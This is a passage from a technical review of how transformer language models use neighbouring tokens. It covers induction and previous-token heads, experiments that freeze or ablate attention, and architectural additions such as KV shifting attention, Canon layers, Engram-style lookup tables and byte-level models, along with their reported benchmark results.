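If early layers specialize in neighbouring tokens, deleting distant text should barely change their output. In a 2023 post, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested this by cutting text down to the last five or ten tokens and comparing the final token's vectors with those from the full text. They first subtracted the average vector so that features shared by all tokens would not inflate the similarity.

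The vectors were most similar in the early layers. Similarity fell gradually up to about Layer 10 and then levelled off. It never reached 1, even in the earliest layers, so those layers also bring in some distant information. The team called this a "soft specialisation". The missing text affected punctuation most, and word fragments and less common words least.

Since every layer adds to the same stream, similarity should decline somewhat with depth even if no layer specializes. The team partly addressed this objection by keeping only the current token and a start-of-text token. Similarity to the full run was then much lower than with five tokens, even just after Layer 0, so nearby tokens contribute from the beginning. But the later decline could still come from small amounts of distant information adding up. Comparing what each layer adds, instead of the running total, would distinguish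 this gradual accumulation from layer specialization.

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024), in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, disrupted attention from a chosen layer onwards. In one test they froze the vectors of all earlier tokens, so that later layers could still attend to them but no longer updated them. Llama-2-7b, Mistral-7B and Yi-6B answered questions about capital cities about as well as usual when the freeze covered the top half of the network. Replacing the earlier tokens' vectors with noise did little harm in roughly the top 30 per cent of layers.

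Another test replaced the vector for "Italy" with the one for "France" in a question about Italy's capital. The models answered "Paris" when the replacement was made below about two thirds of the network's depth. When it was made higher up, they still answered "Rome", presumably because they had already read the country's name.

Skipping attention altogether in the upper layers also did little damage on the capitals questions. Late previous-token heads, like the strong one in Layer 11 of OLMo 1B, may therefore be unnecessary for recalling simple facts. On single-digit sums, however, skipping attention reduced a mathematics model to chance no matter which layer the skipping started from. In a reading test, Mistral-7B matched its normal accuracy only if the freeze began after about 30 of its 32 layers.

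Ben-Artzy and Schwartz propose that models first gather information, then process it internally. In their results, the switch to internal processing happens somewhere between the middle and the last third of the network, far later than the first few layers in which Llama-2-7b assembles a two-piece word. Early binding may well be the first part of a longer gathering phase. The experiments change every earlier token at once, so they can't show how long the neighbouring token in particular remains useful.

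### Copying tokens and copying words

Feucht and colleagues distinguish token induction heads from concept induction heads, both of which depend on binding. They used patching to find the two kinds of heads, then removed heads to check what each kind does.

The patching experiment used prompts in which a multi-token word such as "waxwing" ("w", "ax" and "wing") followed a run of random tokens, and the random tokens were then repeated. A head that copies only the next token should raise the probability of "w", while a head that carries the whole word should also raise the probability of "ax", one token later. Each head's output was patched into a prompt whose first half had been scrambled. A head's concept score was its effect on the second token of real words, and its token score was its effect on the next random token. Few heads ranked near the top on both scores.

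Researchers removed the top-ranked heads while models completed lists of ten words. Without concept induction heads, Llama-2-7b did worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms, but still copied nonsense accurately. Without token induction heads, it could no longer copy nonsense but could still translate. It could still copy English words after either removal, since a model can copy a familiar word by token or by meaning.

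With 32 token induction heads removed, Llama-2-7b paraphrased a passage it was asked to repeat, keeping most of its meaning. Llama-3-8b did the same with computer code, rewriting a loop as an equivalent one-line expression. Both results suggest that the word-level route works without the route that copies exact tokens. The separation between the routes was less clear when token induction heads were removed from Pythia 6.9B.

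Patching also showed that concept heads carry something close to a word's meaning. Feucht and colleagues took the outputs of the top concept heads from a prompt translating "child" from Spanish to Italian and inserted them into a prompt translating a different word from Japanese to Chinese. Llama-2-7b then produced the Chinese word for "child", which it could not easily have done from a vector that only listed the pieces of the Spanish word. For common words, then, the model turns the information gathered at the last piece into a representation it can express in another language.

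The concept heads were concentrated in the early-middle layers, while the token heads were scattered and more likely to be late. This fits poorly with the idea that literal matching should be easier in early layers, before the pieces of a word become hard to read. But the token heads were scored on shuffled tokens, which rarely form words, so the early layers may have had little to merge. Scoring the token heads on the pieces of real words would test the idea more fairly.

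### Retrieval deep in the network

Induction also occurs in later layers. In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) gave models 500 common words in random order and then repeated the word from the middle of the list. Several models gave the highest probability to the word that had originally followed it. The probabilities were low, at about 4 per cent in the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B and under 1 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B, but clearly above those for other words in the list.

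Removing the 100 heads with the highest induction scores cut the figure to 1.4 per cent in Mistral and nearly to zero in Qwen. Removing 100 random heads raised it in both. In a harder task, models saw examples of 14-letter lists being repeated and then had to repeat a new one. The instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B normally followed a letter with the correct next one 98 per cent of the time. This fell to 28 per cent with 50 induction heads removed, and to 90 per cent with 50 random heads removed.

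Bajaj and colleagues also removed heads from only the top or bottom half of the network. Either removal did less damage than removing the same number of heads across all layers. If the important heads were all in one half, removing them there should have done as much damage, so they must be spread through the network.

The heads ranked highest may not be exactly the strongest induction heads. The average induction scores reported for these models range from 0.26 to 0.54, and most heads in a model score about the same. That is hard to reconcile with Xu's finding that most heads in some larger models attend mainly to the first token. Still, the contrast with random heads shows that the ranking reflects something relevant.

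These experiments do not show where late induction heads get their information about preceding tokens. They could read a copy made in the first few layers and carried upwards by the residual stream, or they could depend on later previous-token heads. Removing only the early previous-token heads would help to distinguish these possibilities. If the late induction heads still worked, deeper layers would have to contain another source of the copy.

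Models also do the final copying of a name in their later layers. In *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B prompts such as "Here is a fact: Einstein is my friend", followed by a question about the friend's name. They let the model read the name only within a window of 8, 10 or 12 consecutive layers. The model never produced the answer when the window was in the first half of its 36 layers, but often did when it was in the second half. The productive layers were in two groups, one around Layer 20 and the other near the end.

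The early layers still helped indirectly. In the layers outside the window, He and colleagues put an unrelated name in the same position and let those layers attend to it. Success generally rose even though the name was wrong, especially for windows deep in the network. They conclude that early attention to a position helps late layers extract what is there. Alternatively, blocking attention to the name may leave the residual stream in an unusual state that the later layers handle badly, and any name in that position may correct it.

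The model also did worse when the other words in the prompt could not attend to the name, even though the position producing the answer still could. In almost half of cases, it gave a different form of the name, such as "George" for "Orwell". For two of the five prompts, restoring the other words' attention in Layers 5 and 6 alone brought back many exact answers. The word directly after the name was among those blocked, so He and colleagues may have removed some ordinary token binding. They did not test that word separately.

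## What happens when the architecture supplies neighbouring tokens

If early attention heads use some of their capacity to fetch neighbouring tokens, supplying those neighbours directly should free the heads for other work. The model might then need fewer layers for recall, learn faster or retrieve distant text more reliably. The smeared keys of Olsson and colleagues were an early version of this idea. Later designs supply more than keys, and some let a developer choose the layer where the neighbours are added, so they also provide evidence about the depth at which neighbouring tokens are useful.

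### Shifting keys and values by one position

In KV shifting attention, Xu and colleagues extend the mixing from keys to values. Each head replaces the key and value at position $j$ with

$$\hat{k}_j = \alpha_1 k_j + \alpha_2 k_{j-1}, \qquad \hat{v}_j = \beta_1 v_j + \beta_2 v_{j-1}$$

and learns the four numbers in training. If $\alpha_2$ and $\beta_1$ are 1 and the other two are 0, each position has the preceding token's key and its own value. In the Dursley example, the first "ley" then has the key of "urs" and the value of "ley". A query from the second "urs" matches it, and the head copies "ley", all in one layer. As with smeared keys, the lower bound on one-layer models doesn't apply.

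Xu and colleagues prove that one such layer can represent an idealized induction head exactly. The two-layer construction from *How Transformers Get Rich* only approximates it and needs a residual stream twice as wide.

Small experiments agree with the theory. On random sequences from a vocabulary of 8,000 tokens, a single ordinary layer had great difficulty learning induction. Two ordinary layers learned it perfectly, and one KV shifting layer did so much faster. Four ordinary layers learned no faster than two. When Xu and colleagues cut the width from 1,024 to 8, ordinary attention learned very poorly.

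Part of the speed may come from lucky starting values. Training begins with $\alpha_1$ and $\beta_1$ at random values between 0 and 1, and each is paired with a second number so that the two add up to 1. About one head in a hundred therefore starts with all four numbers within 0.1 of the induction setting.

KV shifting made no difference, at any of three model sizes, when models had to memorize which token follows a pair of tokens. Xu and colleagues generated about 200 pairs, assigned a random third token to each, and trained models to predict it. This task requires combining two adjacent tokens, but one ordinary attention layer can already do that. Shifting seems to help by removing the extra layer that matching needs, not by making pairs of tokens easier to memorize.

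Xu and colleagues also trained language models with 2.9 billion and 19 billion parameters, and reported better performance or faster learning than with ordinary attention. They used private data, so others can't repeat the comparison exactly.

### Canon layers

Allen-Zhu (2025), in Part 4.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, supplies neighbours outside attention as well. A Canon layer takes its name from the musical form in which several voices play the same melody at a delay. It adds to each vector a weighted sum of that vector and the three before it:

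$$h'_t = h_t + \sum_{r=0}^{3} w_r \odot h_{t-r}$$

The symbol $\odot$ means that each dimension has its own weight. The weights are the same at every position and do not depend on the text. A Canon layer can go in four places in a Transformer block: before attention; on the queries, keys and values; before the MLP; and inside the MLP. Using all four adds less than 0.5% to the parameter count of a model the size of GPT-2 small.

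A separate weight for each dimension helps keep a token distinct from its neighbours, as the separate slots do in the induction circuit. For example, the weights (1, −1, 1, −1) turn the vector (1, 1, 1, 1) into (1, −1, 1, −1), which is perpendicular to the original. A later component can then distinguish "urs" as the current token from "urs" as the preceding one. Allen-Zhu found that even fixed random weights improved performance noticeably, whereas a single weight for all dimensions, such as 0.4 for the preceding token, could make a model worse.

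In a recall test on sequences of 500 tokens, a one-layer model with RoPE needed 128 dimensions, while a two-layer model and a one-layer model with Canon both reached 100 per cent accuracy with only 16. Allen-Zhu suggests that a wide single layer can succeed by gathering most of the text into one position, much as the one-layer construction of Hampe and colleagues does.

The gains were larger on a task that requires several recalls in a row. The model reads a shuffled list of links, such as "a leads to c" and "c leads to f", and must name the item $k$ links away from a given one without writing out the steps in between. When each link was only a few tokens long, an ordinary RoPE model almost always failed at four steps, while the same model with Canon layers exceeded 50 per cent accuracy at eight. In a harder version with links of 10 to 14 tokens, the ordinary model failed completely, while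 the Canon model was highly accurate at 16 steps. One Canon layer reaches back only three tokens, so the model must have combined several layers, or used attention, to cover a whole link.

Canon layers also helped models without a position encoding, which had scored close to zero on every task. On most tasks, these models now matched RoPE models with Canon layers, and they did slightly better on the multi-step task. This makes sense, because a Canon layer supplies the previous token, which a single Layer 0 head in such a model can't reliably find. The best results came from combining Canon layers with RoPE on only a quarter of the dimensions.

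### Looking up token sequences in a table

A Canon layer passes on whatever the neighbouring vectors contain. Engram, a design that DeepSeek published in January 2026, instead stores a learned vector for each short sequence of tokens. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, describe the following steps:

1. The module first merges tokens that differ only in details such as capital letters or a leading space. This shrinks a vocabulary of about 129,000 tokens by 23 per cent.
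2. At each position, it takes the last two tokens and the last three tokens. At the end of "Alexander the Great", these are "the Great" and the full name.
3. A hash function, which is a fixed arithmetic formula, turns each sequence into a row number in a table. Eight different functions do this for each sequence length, and the module joins the resulting rows into one vector $e_t$.
4. A gate compares this vector with the current hidden state $h_t$ and decides how much of it to use.
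5. The module adds the result to the residual stream, just before the block's attention.

Hashing is necessary because the merged vocabulary allows nearly 10 billion two-token sequences and about a quadrillion three-token ones. Many sequences must share a row, but two sequences that share a row under one hash function will rarely share rows under all eight. The gate can also suppress a row that doesn't fit the context. Leaving out a detail of the wider architecture, it computes

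$$\alpha_t = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{norm}(h_t)\cdot \mathrm{norm}(W_K e_t)}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \text{output}_t = \alpha_t\, W_V e_t$$

where $\sigma$ gives a value between 0 and 1. A short convolution then mixes in gated vectors from up to nine tokens back, but removing it made little difference.

Engram detokenizes a familiar split word in one step. At "ley", the three-token lookup can return a vector for " Dursley" without attention. It is less clear that the lookup could replace a previous-token head. An induction head needs a key that shows the previous token was "urs", whatever the current token is. Engram uses different rows for "urs" followed by "ley" than for "urs" followed by any other token. The hashing doesn't make those rows similar, although training could do so for common pairs. For a sequence the model never saw in training, the rows contain only their initial values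 or values learned from other sequences that share those rows.

Cheng and colleagues compared two models trained on the same data, each with 26.7 billion parameters, of which 3.8 billion were active on each token. Like OLMoE, both send each token through a few of many alternative MLPs. The Engram model had 55 of these MLPs to choose from per layer instead of 72, and used the saved parameters for its tables. It scored 60.4 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 57.4 for the other model, and 55.9 compared with 50.9 on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. Smaller models did best with 20 to 25 per cent of their spare parameters in the tables. Moving more there eventually made them worse, because a lookup can't replace computation that depends on context.

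The Engram model also retrieved distant text better. In a test with several facts hidden in a long document, it found 97.0 per cent of them, compared with 84.2 per cent for the baseline, even when Cheng and colleagues used an earlier training snapshot to match the two models' loss. They attribute this to the lookup freeing attention from local work, but the test did not measure what the attention heads do.

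This benefit did not appear consistently in smaller models. In *FactorEngram*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained their own version of Engram with a 340-million-parameter Transformer. Adding the memory raised accuracy on the easiest of three retrieval tests from 44.2 to 69.8 per cent but lowered it on the other two, from 47.7 to 37.6 per cent and from 22.1 to 15.0 per cent. Results with a 1-billion-parameter Transformer were also mixed. Their experiments put the memory in the middle of the network by default, which may be too deep for Engram.

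### The best depth for a lookup

To find the best depth, Cheng and colleagues tried a single lookup module in each layer of a 12-layer model in turn. They number layers from 1, so their Layer 2 is Layer 1 here. Validation loss was 1.808 without a lookup and lowest, at 1.770, with the lookup in Layer 1. Layer 0 was worse, and the benefit shrank as the module moved deeper. Splitting the same memory between Layers 1 and 5 gave 1.768, so the single module in Layer 1 achieved about 95 per cent of the improvement from the split version.

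Cheng and colleagues see a trade-off between doing the lookup early and giving the gate enough context. A lookup in Layer 1 comes before the model has used many layers to assemble words. But the gate needs a hidden state with some context, and before Layer 0 the hidden state is only the token's embedding. One round of attention seems to provide enough context.

The best layer has the same number as the layer in Llama-2-7b where Busigin and Pinter found attention bringing in the first piece of a split word. This fits the idea that the lookup replaces word assembly, but the two models differ in too many ways for an exact match to mean much.

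Measurements on a released model support the claim about context. *Let the Gate Decide* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) recorded the gates in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which has lookups in Layers 1 and 14 (its second and fifteenth blocks). Gate strength here is the gate's squared value, summed over the model's parallel branches. On a set of reading passages, the gate for a typical table row in Layer 14 was 4.3 times as strong at its 90th percentile as at its 10th, compared with only 2.0 times in Layer 1. For the Layer 14 row that serves the phrase "a good", the gate was 57 times as strong in "key to a good holiday" as in "there is a good and clear reason". The deeper gate clearly varies more with context, though this doesn't show that its settings are better.

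If the lookup takes over word assembly, later computation should begin in earlier layers. Cheng and colleagues tested this by comparing hidden states at the last tokens of names. Their measure compares which pairs of inputs each model treats as similar, so it works even if the models represent the same information in different directions. The states at layer 5 of the 30-layer Engram model were most similar to those at about layer 12 of the baseline. This report counts layers from zero, so if this comparison also counts from one, these are Layers 4 and 11 here. The logit lens gave a similar result, with early layers closer to the final prediction in the Engram model than in the baseline.

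The seven-layer difference probably overstates the saving for text in general, because a stored sequence should help most at the ends of names. Running the same comparison on ordinary words would give a better estimate. Comparing two baseline models trained from different random weights would also show how much the matching layers vary by chance.

Switching off the lookup in the finished model mainly damaged its factual knowledge. The model kept 29 to 44 per cent of its original scores on factual tests, but 81 to 93 per cent on reading comprehension, where the answer is in the text. The tables therefore store facts about names as well as the identity of words.

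The rest of the network might have been able to store the same facts. On TriviaQA, the Engram model scored 50.7 per cent and would have scored about 15 with the lookup off, but the baseline, which never had a lookup, scored 48.8. Training seems to have moved facts into the tables that it would otherwise have put elsewhere. Cheng and colleagues also warn that the network never learned to work without the module, so switching it off can disrupt more than the information it supplies.

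### Released models with lookups

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash looks up sequences of two, three and four tokens in tables that take up 203 gigabytes, or 40 per cent of the model's stored size. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has one lookup, also in its second block, for sequences of two and three tokens. Chen and colleagues set every table row to zero in both models and measured accuracy on PopQA, a set of questions about mostly obscure people and works. The DeepSeek model's accuracy fell from 52.4 to 15.6 per cent, and the Qwen model's fell from 39.6 to 26.7 per cent. The DeepSeek model still gave well-formed answers, but the facts were wrong.

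Gate size indicates which sequences matter most, and rare names generally had larger gates than common phrases. In the question "Who is the author of The Pianoplayers?", the gate in DeepSeek's second block was 0.035 at "The" and between 0.20 and 0.26 at the three tokens of "Pianoplayers". The larger gates for rare names fit detokenization, since rare names are usually the ones the tokenizer splits.

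The choice of the second block partly reflects timing, so it is only partial evidence about where models need this information. The row numbers depend only on the tokens, so a system can fetch the rows from cheaper memory while the first block is running. A lookup before Layer 0 would leave no time for this. LongCat-Flash-Lite nevertheless adds its lookups to the input embeddings, as Yang and colleagues describe. Google's Gemma 3n also stores extra vectors for use at several depths, but only for single tokens, so they contain no information about neighbouring tokens.

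### Why lookups and Canon layers favour different depths

Engram gets nearly all its benefit from one early layer, but Canon layers do not. When Allen-Zhu used Canon layers only in the first block, the model recovered a small fraction of the full gain. The difference was greatest on the multi-step task with long links, and even greater in models without a position encoding. If both designs only supplied the identity of nearby tokens, supplying it once in an early layer should have been enough for both.

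The difference makes sense if fixed sequences are most useful in early layers, while results computed at neighbouring positions are useful at every depth. A lookup returns the same row in Layer 20 as in Layer 1, and by Layer 20 the model has usually recognized the word already. A Canon layer in Layer 20 mixes in the neighbours' current vectors, which contain results from the previous 20 layers. In the multi-step task, these might include the item that the model has just reached, which a Canon layer in the first block can't supply.

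The contrast may come from the tasks as much as from the designs. Cheng and colleagues measured loss on ordinary text, which is full of names and set phrases. Allen-Zhu's experiment used artificial tasks, many of them with new links in every example, so a table of fixed sequences would help little at any depth.

Results from FactorEngram, designed by Yang and colleagues, are also direct evidence against a general rule that lookups belong in early layers. FactorEngram looks up single tokens as well as sequences of two and three. For each one, it stores a list of weights for combining a set of shared vectors, and the gate adjusts each weight separately. In a 24-layer model, performance generally improved as the lookup moved from the earliest layers towards the middle. Yang and colleagues chose layer 12 for a single module and layers 10 and 12 for a pair. The improvement was greatest in long-context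 retrieval, which the Engram sweep did not measure.

A gate that makes many separate choices probably needs more context than one that only scales a whole vector. That would move the best layer deeper, even though the lookup still depends only on tokens. The best depth would then depend on both whether the stored information is fixed and how the model uses it.

*Lngram* (Zheng, Xia and colleagues, 2026) offers weak evidence that computed results are valuable. Its design falls between a lookup and a Canon layer. It converts each hidden state into short codes and looks up sequences of two or three codes, so the neighbours' computed states determine which rows the model reads. In a 2-billion-parameter model, Lngram scored 0.62 percentage points higher on average than Engram when both were placed in the same two layers. But Lngram also gives every sequence of codes its own row, so some of the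 gain may come from avoiding shared rows. The comparison also covered only those two layers.

Allen-Zhu proposes a different explanation, in which a model learns one-step problems before longer chains. To support a longer chain, earlier layers at earlier positions may have to keep information that was useless for shorter ones, and the training signal must reach those layers and positions to correct them. A Canon layer in every block gives the signal a direct path to neighbouring positions, whereas attention provides such a path only after the model has learned which positions to attend to.

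In some experiments, Canon layers barely changed the learning curves for one-step problems but greatly improved results on longer chains, which supports this explanation. Allen-Zhu therefore describes the benefit as faster learning, and expects that an ordinary RoPE model could reach similar accuracy with unlimited training.

The two explanations are compatible, but two experiments could help separate them. The first model would give each Canon layer the neighbours' original embeddings instead of their current vectors. If it worked almost as well, access to computed results would not be the main benefit. If it worked poorly, the path for the training signal could still be the reason, because the change would remove most of that path too. A second model could use the current vectors but block the training signal from passing back through the Canon layers.

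A simpler and more useful experiment on shallow copying would be to train models on ordinary text with Canon layers in one block at a time, as Cheng and colleagues did with Engram. This would show whether neighbours' current vectors help most in early layers when the data and the measure are the same.

### Canon layers in larger models

The artificial tasks don't show whether Canon layers help in ordinary language models. At a common academic scale, 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, the improvement was generally smaller than the variation between random seeds. In Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained larger models for longer and found a consistent gain. The table compares Llama-style models trained on 1 trillion tokens. BabiLong contains questions about facts scattered through long texts, and Just Read Twice tests whether a model can find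 answers in a given text.

| Parameters | MMLU, without and with Canon | BabiLong | Just Read Twice | Training tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 44.5, 47.0 | 36.0, 45.3 | 56.6, 57.8 | 25% |
| 3 billion | 53.2, 56.1 | 42.4, 49.4 | 58.1, 59.8 | 32% |
| 8 billion | 60.6, 62.4 | 51.3, 55.3 | 64.7, 64.8 | 28% |

The last column shows how much sooner the Canon model reached the ordinary model's final MMLU score. Each model was trained at two learning rates. On an average of 13 standard tests, even the worse Canon run beat the better ordinary run at every size, so the gain is unlikely to come from a lucky choice of learning rate.

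The gains may not come from the Canon layers alone. The Canon models in the table also use RoPE on only a quarter of each head's dimensions, while the ordinary models use it on all of them, so every comparison changes both things at once. Part 4.1 found that using less RoPE improves performance on longer texts when Canon layers are present, so the confound matters most for BabiLong, where the gains are largest. A full set of Canon models with unchanged RoPE would separate the two effects.

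Evidence from models with linear attention avoids this problem. These models summarize earlier text in a memory of fixed size instead of attending to every token, and most already include a short convolution over nearby tokens. Adding Canon layers in three more places raised the MMLU score of a simple design, GLA5, from 61.3 to 63.0 at 8 billion parameters. Gated DeltaNet, which has a more elaborate rule for updating its memory, gained about half as much as GLA5 on the standard tests. Mamba2, another elaborate design, gained little. With Canon layers, GLA5 came within 0.3 points of Gated DeltaNet at every size. Allen-Zhu concludes that much of the added complexity in these designs may serve to mix neighbouring tokens.

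The large models could not confirm the most striking result from the small ones, a gain on chains of 8 or 16 steps, because they barely manage two. In a two-step test, a model reads that Ann was born in 1987 and that Bob was born in the same year as Ann, then has to give Bob's year of birth without writing out the steps. With three such pairs in the text, guessing among the years gives 33 per cent accuracy. The 8-billion-parameter Transformers reached about 50 per cent, but most of that advantage disappeared when 500 unrelated tokens separated the statements.

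Two much larger open models, Inkling with 975 billion parameters and Marin with 535 billion, now include similar convolutions. Both apply them to keys and to the outputs of attention and the MLPs. Inkling also applies them to values, much as KV shifting does. Developers evidently consider local mixing worth the small overhead, but that doesn't show whether the convolutions replace copying heads. Counting previous-token heads in otherwise identical models with and without Canon layers would test that directly.

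### Byte-level models

A tokenizer also supplies neighbours, since it merges frequent sequences before the network processes them. A byte-level model has no tokenizer and takes text as a series of bytes, usually one per character in English, so it has to assemble even common words itself.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Byte Language Models*, trained such a model with 28 layers and 1 billion parameters, then gave it short strings of English words to copy, with the spaces removed so that nothing marked where a word ended. In the intermediate layers, attention concentrated on a few positions near the word boundaries, and several consecutive bytes attended to the same position. This resembles the concept induction heads of Feucht and colleagues, which attend to the ends of words.

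Attention patterns alone can't show that these positions contain enough information for later layers. Wang and colleagues therefore divided the text into pieces of about four bytes on average. For a range of layers, they replaced the vectors in each piece with their mean, so the model worked with one vector per piece before returning to separate bytes. They did not train the model further to adapt it to this change.

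Performance began to recover when the averaging started around layer 17. With averaging in layers 21 to 27, a quarter of the network, the model did almost as well as usual on several tests. That is much deeper than in Llama-2-7b, where patching after layer 6 was enough to transfer most of a six-piece word's identity.

The two experiments measure different things, however. Averaging discards the order of the bytes and dilutes any information about the word that the model has gathered at one position, so it could fail in a layer that already represents whole words. The late recovery shows when the model no longer needs separate vectors for the bytes, which may be well after it has assembled the word. Keeping the last vector in each piece, instead of an average, would be a fairer test of when the units form.

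The same intervention harmed a model with an ordinary tokenizer at almost every depth. This suggests that where averaging is harmless, the reason isn't simply that late layers do little. But ordinary tokens are already about four bytes long, so averaging several of them can merge different words, and the two models may have lost different kinds of information.

The byte model's architecture also supplied information about neighbouring bytes. Wang and colleagues looked up learned vectors for short byte sequences and added them to the input embeddings. Three quarters of the layers used Gated DeltaNet, with a convolution 16 bytes wide, enough to cover most English words. The model therefore learned its units without a tokenizer, but not through attention alone. A byte-level Transformer without either aid would show how many layers attention needs to build the same units.
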